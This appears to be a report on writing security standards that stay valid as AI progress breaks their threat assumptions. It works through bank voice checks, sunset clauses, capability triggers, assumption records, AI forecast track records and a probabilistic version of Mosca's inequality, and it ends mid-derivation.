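# Designing safety standards that stay sound as AI advances on an uncertain schedule

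## Why safety standards outlive their assumptions

A safety standard is a set of written requirements that lets people rely on things they cannot check themselves, such as a caller's identity or the privacy of a message. Governments, industry bodies and companies write these standards to last for years because the phones, identity cards and bank systems built to meet them take years to replace.

Each such standard rests on at least one threat assumption, which is a belief about what attackers cannot do. A face check, in which an app compares a live selfie with an identity document, relies on attackers being unable to fake a live view of somebody else's face. A watermark, a hidden signal that marks an image or text as machine-made, relies on nobody being able to remove the signal without spoiling the content. A company that offers a dangerous AI model only to vetted customers assumes that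 nobody else has an equally capable model. An encryption algorithm relies on nobody being able to solve a certain mathematical problem in a useful length of time.

A breaking capability is an ability that makes a threat assumption false once attackers have it. When attackers acquire it, the standard stays in force and auditors keep certifying products against it, even though the protection is gone. AI progress can help attackers acquire the capability sooner, but nobody knows how much sooner.

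### A bank that knows its callers by voice

Some banks identify callers by voice. Software turns a customer's speech into a voiceprint, a numerical description of the voice, and compares each later caller's voice with it. Barclays and Vanguard were using the technique with some customers when Fortune (2013) described it as a way to avoid security questions about a mother's maiden name. A year later, *Schwab voice ID Service* invited clients of the US broker Charles Schwab to say "my voice is my password", though the firm kept PINs for higher-risk transactions.

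The threat assumption was that only the customer could produce the customer's voice, though firms did not always put it that way. The investment company Fidelity promises on an undated customer page that a voice print "cannot be duplicated", and explains that it stores an encrypted representation that works only with its own system. This addresses theft of the stored file, but an attacker with a good synthetic copy of the customer's voice does not need the file.

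Then voice cloning became cheap. Synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, according to the US trade magazine ABA Banking Journal (2026), though that figure doesn't show how common the attacks were. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" the voiceprint (Fortune, 2025). This was his opinion, not a measurement, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reached a similar practical conclusion that same month. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set the rules for logging in to government services, bar voice comparison.

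The previous version dated from 2017, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. NIST released the first draft of its replacement, *Digital Identity Guidelines*, in December 2022. The final text came more than two and a half years after that draft and eight years after the 2017 version.

The ban also does not apply to private banks. PLANADVISER's *Businesses Want Cybersecurity to Protect Voice Recordings, per Survey*, reporting on a 2026 survey, still lists Fidelity, Schwab and the pension provider TIAA among firms that use voice tools to verify customers. TIAA, which introduced the method in 2016, says it has kept adapting the technology to AI-generated voices and that trained staff watch for unusual calls. Its check may well be stronger than the original design, but it relies on a new threat assumption, that the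 firm's staff and software can tell a synthetic voice from a real one, which could also become false.

### How AI-driven expiry differs from ordinary ageing

Engineers know how to plan for protections that wear out gradually. Cryptographers, for instance, measure an algorithm's strength in bits, where 112 bits means that the best known attack needs about 2^112 operations. If attackers' computing power doubles every two years, the algorithm loses one bit of margin in that time, and a standards body can work out decades ahead when the margin will run out. But a mathematical shortcut that cut the number of operations by a factor of 2^30 would remove 30 bits at once, as much as 60 years of growth in computing power at that rate.

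AI progress can cause the second kind of loss in mathematics and other fields. A bank that adopted voice checks in 2014 had no table showing how long they would stay secure. Speech synthesis might have caught up in five years or in twenty-five. When it did catch up, fraud multiplied within a year, less time than many large organisations need to buy and install a new system. Fraud figures also lag behind the technology, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool.

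The ability may exist for some time before the public hears of it. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that in December 2026 US officials urged a faster replacement of current cryptography after AI companies disclosed discoveries to the government. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) traces the warnings to unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, while *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that officials saw no immediate threat. A standards committee that follows only the published literature would have learned of such findings late. Unlike these companies, a criminal group with a comparable result would have no reason to tell anyone.

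One advance can also break several protections at once. In comments on NIST's draft, the US privacy group EPIC warned that generative AI would make both faces and voices easier to fake, and PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) adds customers' behaviour to the list. A backup adds little protection if the advance that defeats the main check defeats it too. Suppose the bank uses face checks as a backup for voice checks and gives each a 20 percent chance of failing by 2028. If the two failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 4 percent. If a single improvement in generative AI would defeat both, the chance would be close to 20 percent.

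Banks are now working on combinations such as voice plus a PIN, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. The PIN is useful because it depends on a different assumption, that the attacker does not know it. Better speech synthesis does not reveal the PIN, although a convincing fake call from "the bank" may trick the customer into revealing it.

### Sunset clauses, triggers, reviews and the replaceable part

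Standards have three common ways to handle an assumption that may fail. One is a sunset clause, which ends a rule, approval or credential on a set date unless someone renews it. The bank's approval of voice checks might lapse at the end of 2028 unless its security committee votes to extend it. FINRA (2025), the body that oversees US brokerage firms, used a stricter version, with no renewal, for one of its own systems. It stopped offering text-message and voice authentication to new users after 1 September 2025 and ended both for everyone on 31 December. ("Voice" there seems to mean a code delivered by phone call, not a voiceprint.) An end date is useful because it takes effect even if nobody has noticed a problem. But whoever picks the date is guessing, and if the assumption fails three years earlier, customers are exposed for those three years.

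A capability trigger requires a stated action when a measured AI capability reaches a stated level. For example, the bank might have to stop accepting voice alone for transfers within thirty days of independent testers finding that synthetic voices pass the check in more than one attempt in a hundred. The rule responds to measured capability, so it doesn't rely on a forecast of when AI will reach that level. It does rely on someone running the test and on the testers having tools as good as the attackers', which is uncertain because attackers may have found methods that they keep private.

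A scheduled review is a duty to re-examine a standard at fixed intervals, but it does not change the standard automatically. Once a year, the bank's committee looks at fraud figures and new research and decides what to do. It can respond to a threat that nobody foresaw when drafting the rule, but it can also record its concern in the minutes and leave the rule unchanged.

None of these helps much if the bank has nothing to switch to. Migration time is how long it takes, once the decision is made, to replace a failed protection everywhere it matters. If the bank needs eighteen months to enrol its customers in another method, a trigger that fires on the day of the break still leaves eighteen months in which voice checks protect nobody or customers cannot use their accounts by phone. So for all three devices, the part of the system that rests on the doubtful assumption must be replaceable without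 removing the rest. A bank can drop voice fairly quickly if its phone software accepts any approved method of identification, but not if it built its whole call centre around voiceprints.

For example, the federal identity guidelines require cryptographic keys to meet the minimum strength set in the latest revision of a separate document, which was 112 bits when the guidelines were published. NIST can raise that minimum without revising the guidelines. NIST also observes that authenticators' resistance to attack typically degrades as threats evolve, and it keeps a "restricted" category for weaker methods that some public services still need. In 2025 the only method in that category was login codes sent over the public telephone network. A service that accepts a restricted method must offer users an unrestricted alternative and must write a migration plan in advance for when the method is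 no longer acceptable.

### Two traditions of retiring old rules

Cryptographers have long practice in withdrawing protections before they fail. Standards bodies publish lists of approved algorithms and retire them in stages. A deprecated algorithm is discouraged but still permitted, and a disallowed one is no longer approved. Cryptographers also plan around the protection period, which is how long data protected today must stay protected. This matters because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, explains that some data collected today could still do damage if somebody decrypted it a decade from now. An algorithm that will hold for five more years is therefore already too weak for a secret that must last ten. The voice check does not have this problem, because a voice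 cloned in 2026 cannot authorise a transfer in 2016. Replacing algorithms in time depends on crypto-agility, which NIST (2025) defines as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms while preserving security and ongoing operations.

Code bodies revise building codes on a regular cycle, and the new rules bind new construction. Older buildings generally remain under the code in force when they were built until an owner makes major alterations or changes the building's use. Authorities order owners to strengthen existing buildings only for serious dangers. This tolerance for the installed base (the devices, credentials, buildings or files already in use under an older version of a standard) keeps revision affordable. If every new edition forced every owner to rebuild, legislators would adopt few new editions. The practice carries over to security standards only in part, because fraudsters,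 unlike earthquakes, seek out outdated targets, such as a bank that still accepts voice alone as proof of identity.

### What an AI timeline forecast is

Both traditions need some idea of when the danger will arrive. For AI, that idea comes from timeline forecasts, which give probabilities for the date on which AI will reach a defined milestone. Forecasters usually lead with the median, the date by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached the milestone. Some forecasters survey panels of people, while others extrapolate trends in test results.

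Forecasts of AI progress differ widely. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Survey results also vary substantially with how a question is framed, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field.

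Forecasts also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives two forecasters' median dates for the arrival of an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Within three months, one median had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and the other from early 2032 to mid 2030. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had reported evidence in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had already sped up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. If they are right, all three June medians were too late.

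None of these milestones is the ability to imitate a customer well enough to fool this bank. Voice cloning became a problem for banks before AI reached any of them, so a forecast of general progress is not enough to predict when a particular protection will fail.

A standard-setter therefore starts with the protection, before turning to the forecast, by writing down what the standard assumes attackers cannot do and what would show that they now can. The standard-setter then sets a planning date, by which replacement must be complete, using the early tail of a forecast rather than its middle. The next step is to choose a sunset clause, a capability trigger, a scheduled review, or a combination of these, and to set the level at which a trigger fires, the interval between reviews, and the time allowed for products already in use. After that, the standard-setter works out how to make the failing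 part replaceable. This report tests the method on public-key cryptography, identity checks, watermarks and access controls, starting with cryptography, which already has a retirement schedule that events have overtaken.

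## Writing down what the standard assumes

Committees seldom list their assumptions, so somebody usually has to extract the threat assumptions from the standard and its background papers. The US Army had a similar problem around 1990. It was planning combat doctrine up to thirty years ahead while the Soviet Union was breaking up, and extrapolating from current trends no longer worked. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes another approach, which the research organisation RAND developed for the Army. The method starts from an existing plan and identifies what must be true for it to succeed.

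### Finding the assumptions that matter

In this method, an assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies what an organisation does or plans to do. Dewar and colleagues call an assumption important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly if it proved false. For instance, the Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces. This assumption was not important, because the Army's doctrine would stay the same if it fought alone. The Army also assumed that its long-range weapons would work, which was important because the doctrine would be seriously weakened without them. In a 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar replaced "important" with "load-bearing".

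A load-bearing assumption needs attention if it is also vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make it false within the planning period. The standard's writers have to state the period, because every assumption is vulnerable over a long enough one. For the bank that identifies callers by voice, the period might run to the end of 2028.

Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find and often the most useful to identify. RAND's team found 23 assumptions behind the Army's draft doctrine, 15 explicit and eight unstated. Of the nine it printed as examples, arguably only the unstated ones were important.

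One way to find assumptions is to look for sentences that record a choice. In an army's plan, "We will stress offensive operations" suggests a belief about the world that makes attacking a better bet than defending. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is uninformative because no army would choose the opposite. The same is true of a line promising strong security in the bank's rulebook, but a line that lets callers who pass the voice check move money without a PIN depends on a belief about what impostors can do.

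Finding out what might break an assumption calls for different people. RAND asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a thirty-year sleep and having to say what the Army should now be doing. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. One question was whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield, so at least one expert thought they might not. The bank could give the same exercise to people who build speech software and know nothing about banking. Dewar and colleagues thought outsiders were almost preferable at this stage, though all their own participants worked at RAND and nearly half were serving officers.

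This leads to three kinds of follow-up: signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. It should be hard to fake, which rules out a software vendor's own test results. A shaping action tries to keep the assumption true, while a hedging action prepares for its failure. In Dewar's example of driving to a restaurant in an unreliable car, repairing the car is shaping and arranging to borrow the neighbour's is hedging. The bank shapes when it buys software that detects synthetic speech, and hedges when it enrols customers in a second method.

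There is little evidence that the method improves outcomes. Dewar and colleagues conceded that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method, and judged theirs by whether planners found it useful. In one of the book's examples, a manufacturer learned from the exercise in late 2000 that its plans assumed an endless boom. The market turned before the company had fully considered the alternative, and by then it could do little about it.

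### Aviation's rule for software tools

Aviation goes further by tying an approval to the conditions under which it was granted. Companies that write aircraft software use other programs, called tools, to generate or check their code. If a checking tool misses an error, the error may end up in an aircraft, so a company must qualify the tool, by producing evidence that it does the job, before relying on it instead of a manual check. The standard for this is DO-330, published in 2011. As Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215*, a qualification covers use on only one system, and a company that wants to use the tool again faces one of three cases.

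The company may reuse the tool as it is if the tool's version, its data, its operating environment and what the user needs it to do are all unchanged, and the new project does not demand a higher level of assurance. If only the environment has changed, for example through a workstation upgrade, the company must show that the original test conditions still represent those in which the tool will run. It must also re-examine its own acceptance tests, but it can do all this without the tool's maker. If the tool itself has changed, an impact analysis must identify which checks to repeat.

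Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, summarizes the rule for a changed environment as invalidation by default, with the burden of proof on the applicant. The wording is Zietsman's, but official guidance is consistent with it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), from the US aviation regulator, makes applicants responsible for producing the evidence. For certain tools qualified under an earlier standard, it also calls for an impact analysis whenever the tool or its environment changes.

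The default matters most when nobody knows whether a protection still works. Suppose a much better voice-cloning program appears and nobody has tried it on the bank's system. If approval stands until somebody disproves it, voice checks continue, and the people best placed to disprove them are criminals, who won't report what they find. If approval lapses unless the bank renews the evidence, the bank has to run the test, and it has the access and money to do so. The drawback is that the bank will sometimes suspend a check that still works. Aviation rules limit this drawback by requiring little new work when little has changed.

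To suit a security standard, the rule has to count attackers' abilities as part of the environment, and somebody has to monitor them. A company knows when it has upgraded its own workstations, but the bank may not know when attackers get better software. The bank's own equipment would stay the same, so under a literal reading of DO-330, nothing would have changed even if the bank's protection had collapsed.

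### Do AI rules state when they expire?

Zietsman proposes applying the aviation rule to the documents that govern AI systems, such as company policies and system prompts (the standing instructions given to an AI model). Each document would name the events that end its validity, a time limit that applies regardless of events, and the person who must start the revalidation. Zietsman also suggests that a document should lapse when its founding assumptions fail, even if no particular event has occurred. Zietsman's example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose safety argument assumes perfect sensors. If the sensors are imperfect, the argument fails even if the software meets its specification. Of the proposals, this lapse condition is the closest to a threat assumption and, by Zietsman's account, the least developed.

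The paper also claims that no current AI governance instrument includes a condition for when it becomes outdated. The direct evidence is a set of 34 instruction files and similar documents, which five AI models scored for several qualities. All 34 scored zero on whether they included an expiry condition. Zietsman designed the scoring scheme and admits the circularity, but the zero scores are believable because it is easy to check whether a file includes such a condition. However, the result covers only these files, not laws or industry standards.

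For those, Zietsman relies on a separate audit of nine sectors, which found some near-exceptions. By Zietsman's account, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 requires a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, with defined triggers for revalidating it. Zietsman sets the standard aside because it does not cover the document that instructs an AI system. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is a stronger counterexample because it limits certificates for high-risk AI systems to five years and requires a reassessment to extend them. So the broad claim is wrong, but a narrower one looks sound: people who write instructions for AI systems rarely say when those instructions expire, and regulators rarely require them to.

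### Approving the change in advance

Medical devices are another near-exception, and a more useful model. A manufacturer whose device uses AI will want to keep improving the software after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can describe its planned changes in the original application, along with their expected effects and its methods for data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updates. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each, though some modifications still require one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device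 regulators has finalised principles for such plans.

A change control plan covers changes the manufacturer intends to make. It wouldn't help a bank detect that criminals could now defeat its voice check. But because the regulator has already assessed the replacement and the test for it, the bank avoids a delay that would hurt it badly. Approving a fallback at the same time as the main protection can prevent the same delay under a safety standard.

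### A record for each assumption

These ideas fit into a short record with eight fields, with one record for each assumption the standard depends on. Below is a record the bank's security committee might write in December 2026. The bank and its figures are invented, but the outside evidence is real.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Until the end of 2028, an impostor using a synthetic copy of a customer's voice will pass the telephone voice check in no more than one attempt in a hundred. |
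| Attacker | A fraud group with public recordings of the customer, leaked account details and software that anybody can buy or download. Bank staff are outside this entry. |
| Breaking capability | Producing speech, live on a call, that the bank's software accepts as the customer's. |
| Current evidence | The bank has not tested its check against current cloning software. ABA Banking Journal reported a roughly twentyfold rise in synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions in 2024. NIST barred voice comparison for US government logins in 2025. |
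| Indicator | The share of attempts in which independent testers with current software pass the check. They test every quarter, and the assumption fails above one in a hundred. |
| Owner | The head of telephone security, by name, who can switch off voice-only transfers without asking the committee. |
| Migration time | Eighteen months from the decision, to enrol all customers in approval through the bank's app. |
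| Fallback | At once: the customer's existing PIN, with a low transfer limit. Permanently: approval in the app, using a cryptographic key stored on the customer's phone. |

The evidence field is the weakest. Under the aviation default, a bank that had not run its own test could not keep accepting voice alone for transfers, whatever it suspected about the state of voice cloning.

The record also shows what to do first. Dewar and colleagues ask how soon an assumption may fail, how well anyone can see the failure coming, and how long the response takes. This assumption may have failed already, and a quarterly test cannot give eighteen months' warning, so the bank should start enrolling customers in the app now. It can switch to PINs in a day, so that step could wait for a test result if the bank gets one soon. (Estimating when an assumption will fail, and choosing the level at which an indicator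 counts, are separate jobs.)

The app needs its own record, which should state its assumptions that attackers cannot break the cryptography behind the key, get hold of the phone or talk the customer into pressing "approve".

### Where records go wrong

The most common fault is probably writing an assumption too vague to be proved wrong. Almost no fraud report could disprove "Voice identification offers strong protection," because nobody has said how strong. A good check is to ask the author which test result would make them withdraw the assumption. If they can't name one, the assumption needs a number, a type of attacker or a date.

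It is harder to notice when nobody owns an assumption. The bank may think that its software supplier tests against new cloning tools, while the supplier thinks that the bank's fraud team would notice a problem. The best-placed observer may well be outside the organisation, as Dewar and colleagues point out, but then the planners have to make sure that this observer can and will do the monitoring. An owner also needs the power to act, because someone who can only write to a committee can document a failure but not prevent it.

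The lack of a fallback also biases how the committee judges evidence. If the only response to a failed test is to close telephone banking, the committee will find reasons to doubt the test. Naming a face check as the fallback would help little, because the same advance in AI could defeat both the face check and the original check.

A list of assumptions can also be too long. Dewar and colleagues set no exact limit, but say that 2,000 is clearly too many. If planners must cut, they should keep the assumptions with the highest product of importance and probability of failure, and the organisation's leaders should agree to each deletion. Some deleted assumptions will still turn out to matter. Before 1989, for example, it would have seemed sensible to delete the assumption that the Soviet threat in Europe would continue.

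### Does a published list help attackers?

One objection is that a list of assumptions also gives attackers a list of targets. This objection is weak for some fields. Anyone who phones the bank learns that it checks voices, and cryptographers have long designed systems assuming that the enemy knows everything except the key. Other fields would help a criminal, because the latest test result shows how often an attack works and the migration time shows how long the opportunity will last.

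The record's owner should publish the assumption, the attacker and the breaking capability, but show the test results, the migration time and the details of the fallback only to auditors and the regulator. Dewar and colleagues also accept that an organisation may have to review some assumptions in private. Keeping the whole record secret would exclude outsiders, who are good at spotting what is missing. Dewar recommends giving them the list with the note "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", and reports that some of the most critical hidden assumptions come to light this way. Someone also needs to check the confidential fields for omissions, preferably someone who does not report to the record's owner.

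## Turning AI forecasts into planning dates

An assumption record lists how long a replacement will take. To know when to begin, the record's owner also needs an estimate of when the assumption will fail, and most people would start from published forecasts of AI progress. The dates in enough of these forecasts have passed to show how far to trust them. Most forecasts of AI's technical abilities predicted slower progress than occurred, some by a wide margin.

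### How AI forecasts have done

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions related to threats facing humanity. Of the 38 questions that have resolved, four asked how AI would do on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results AI achieved, and experts 24.6 percent. The worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

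Four questions are a small sample, and a single burst of progress could exceed all four forecasts at once. But the same forecasters did not underestimate progress in every technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. More broadly, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although they showed a systematic bias on some highly consequential subjects.

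AI had already surprised forecasters before the tournament. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest to predict progress on two benchmarks. AI scored 50.3 percent on one, a result that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) places in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that by the contest's second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

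A later group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the predictions 421 people made for the end of 2025. They came mainly through a newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so they were unusually bullish.

| What they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
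| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |

The forecasters' largest benchmark error was on Cybench, whose tasks include exploiting weaknesses in web applications. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI's risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high during 2025, and it did. They correctly expected the company's cybersecurity level to rise, giving that a 60 percent chance. Still, the forecasts were best on general research skills and worse on some of the abilities that attackers would want, which is a concern for anyone writing a security standard.

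AI progress in 2026 outpaced even optimistic forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. Todd also reports that in December 2024, the median respondent to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* expected AI to solve an open mathematics problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

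Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of AI progress, and planners can avoid both mistakes. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd's early forecasts assumed a pace between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also misread benchmark scores. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20, so a score that looks stuck near zero may be climbing steadily.

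The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest problems, rose from about 5 percent when the tier opened in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. The best models scored under 1 percent at its launch in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November a model had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, in results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A committee that met every March would have seen a test no model could do, and by its next meeting the test would be largely solved. Neither benchmark measures the ability to defeat a protection, but both show that a low score doesn't mean a high one is years away.

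### Revisions and disagreement

Published timelines also move a lot, in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025. Late that year, his estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work, moved from about 2027 to about 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the gap between those years "a distinction of limited operational consequence". That may be true for a government planning in general terms. But suppose a protection takes three years to replace and would fail at about the time AGI arrived. Under the first estimate, its owner was already too late to replace it, while the second left about a year to spare.

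Kokotajlo's group then moved its dates earlier in the first months of 2026. In August its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) left them nearly unchanged, with events running at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in AI 2027. Two of the three forecasters set their own dates later than their model's output, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. Less than three months later, however, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount that AI 2027 had not projected for another five months. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Forecasters who suspect an unknown fault in their model would do better to widen their range of dates at both ends than to move its middle.

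All these dates are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A planner who expects governments or companies to slow it down can use somewhat later dates.

Larger panels give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AGI. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional on nearly all tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters' median was 2047.

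The panel answered before the November evidence, and its forecast on a shorter-term question already looked too slow. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR, which tests AI models, measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Forecasts differ partly because of how the questions are worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their median prediction was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two events that sound almost alike. A planner who takes a date from a survey should also record how the survey defined the event, which often has little bearing on the standard.

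### From a general milestone to one capability

Attackers may gain the ability to break a standard long before AGI, as with voice cloning. A particular protection can also keep working after the date given in a general forecast, since AI could do every office job and still be unable to guess a random PIN.

Forecasters are also often talking about different stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use and its effects on society. It recommends that security measures respond to the first stage, which is sensible for a government watching AI laboratories. But a threat assumption fails when attackers get the capability, which may happen months after a laboratory has it, or before the public knows that anyone has it.

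The owner of an assumption record can turn the assumption into a question that a forecaster could answer and someone could later score. For example, the owner could ask "In which quarter will independent testers, using software anyone can buy, first pass this check in more than 1% of attempts?" instead of "When will AI defeat voice identification?", which is too vague to score. If the bank has run that test for two years, it can plot the results on a logarithmic scale and extend the trend.

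This simple method is hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the median of all their forecasts did better than an extension of the current trend. The institute adds that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favor such methods. In AI, the trend has sometimes steepened, so the bank should also ask people who build speech software what could make the software's test results jump, and give those possibilities some weight.

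If AI is about to speed up AI research, many specific capabilities will arrive sooner than their own trends suggest, and several may arrive together. A general forecast of that speed-up is therefore a reason to put more probability on early dates for every assumption in the list, though it isn't enough to set the date for any one of them.

### Mosca's inequality

A simple rule from cryptography turns a forecast of when a capability will arrive into a date to start preparing. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) asked whether organisations would be ready when quantum computers broke the public-key encryption then in use, and argued that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time had to replace it even sooner than others.

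Let M be the migration time in years and S the protection period. An organisation that decides today finishes after M years. Until then it goes on protecting new data in the old way, and the last item it protects like this, just before the changeover, must stay safe for S years more. So the old protection has to hold for M + S years. If the breaking capability arrives after T years, something is exposed whenever

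M + S > T.

If a hospital needs three years to replace its encryption and must keep each record secret for ten years, the old encryption has to last thirteen years. If it fails after twelve, an attacker who copied the encrypted files can read records from the third year of the migration while they should still be secret, even though the hospital finished switching nine years earlier. For a voice check or a payment approval, the secrecy period S is zero.

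The inequality treats T as known, which it never is. Mosca's own note gave a chance of a break by a certain year. (Forecasts for quantum computers have changed a good deal since.) The natural extension is to replace T with the whole forecast. Let F(t) be the probability that the capability arrives within t years, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution. If the organisation starts after a delay, the chance that something is exposed is

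F(start + M + S).

The bank's voice check may have failed already, so a forecast adds little there and matters more for the app that replaces it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bank's specialists see a 10 percent chance that attackers will be able to forge approvals in the app within two years and a 50 percent chance within six. A lognormal curve fits these estimates, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time T follows a bell curve. It suits waiting times because it never goes below zero and allows for a very long wait. The chance that attackers can forge approvals within t years is then F(t) = Φ(ln(t/6) / 0.857), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve and 0.857 is the spread that puts 10 percent at two years.

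| Migration time | Start | Replacement complete | Chance that the break comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | now | year 1 | 2% |
| 1 year | in two years | year 3 | 21% |
| 3 years | now | year 3 | 21% |
| 3 years | in two years | year 5 | 42% |
| 3 years | in three years | year 6 | 50% |

The last row shows the problem with planning for the median. If the median forecast is six years and a bank schedules its work to finish in year six, it has a 50 percent chance of failure, even if the forecast is perfect and the project finishes on time. If the project runs a year late, the chance rises to 57 percent.

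Waiting two years doubles the chance of exposure for the three-year migration, from 21 to 42 percent. It also roughly quadruples the average time without protection, from about two and a half months to about ten. That average covers all possible dates of the break, including those that do no harm.

The bank will know more in two years, but that doesn't justify waiting. Ten of the 42 percentage points are the chance that the break comes during the wait. If no break comes in those two years, the chance of one during the three-year migration that follows is 35 percent, compared with 21 percent if the bank had started at once.

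Some breaks, such as a mathematical shortcut, follow no trend that a planner can extend, and may come next month or never. The planner can then guess a constant yearly chance of a break and use the same formula. At 3 percent a year, a three-year migration carries a 9 percent chance of exposure. Adding a ten-year protection period raises the chance to 33 percent.

### Which percentile?

Choosing a planning date means choosing how large F may be. That depends on the consequences of being early or late.

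Suppose that each year between the finished replacement and the break costs C. This covers the price of running a dearer or clumsier system before anyone needed it, and the lost use of equipment that still worked. Suppose that each year between the break and the finished replacement costs L, mostly in fraud. Now consider putting off completion by one more day. If the capability has already arrived, which has probability F, the bank suffers another day of L. If it hasn't, the bank saves a day of C. Delay is worthwhile as long as (1 − F) × C is greater than F × L, so the best completion date is the one where

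F = C / (C + L).

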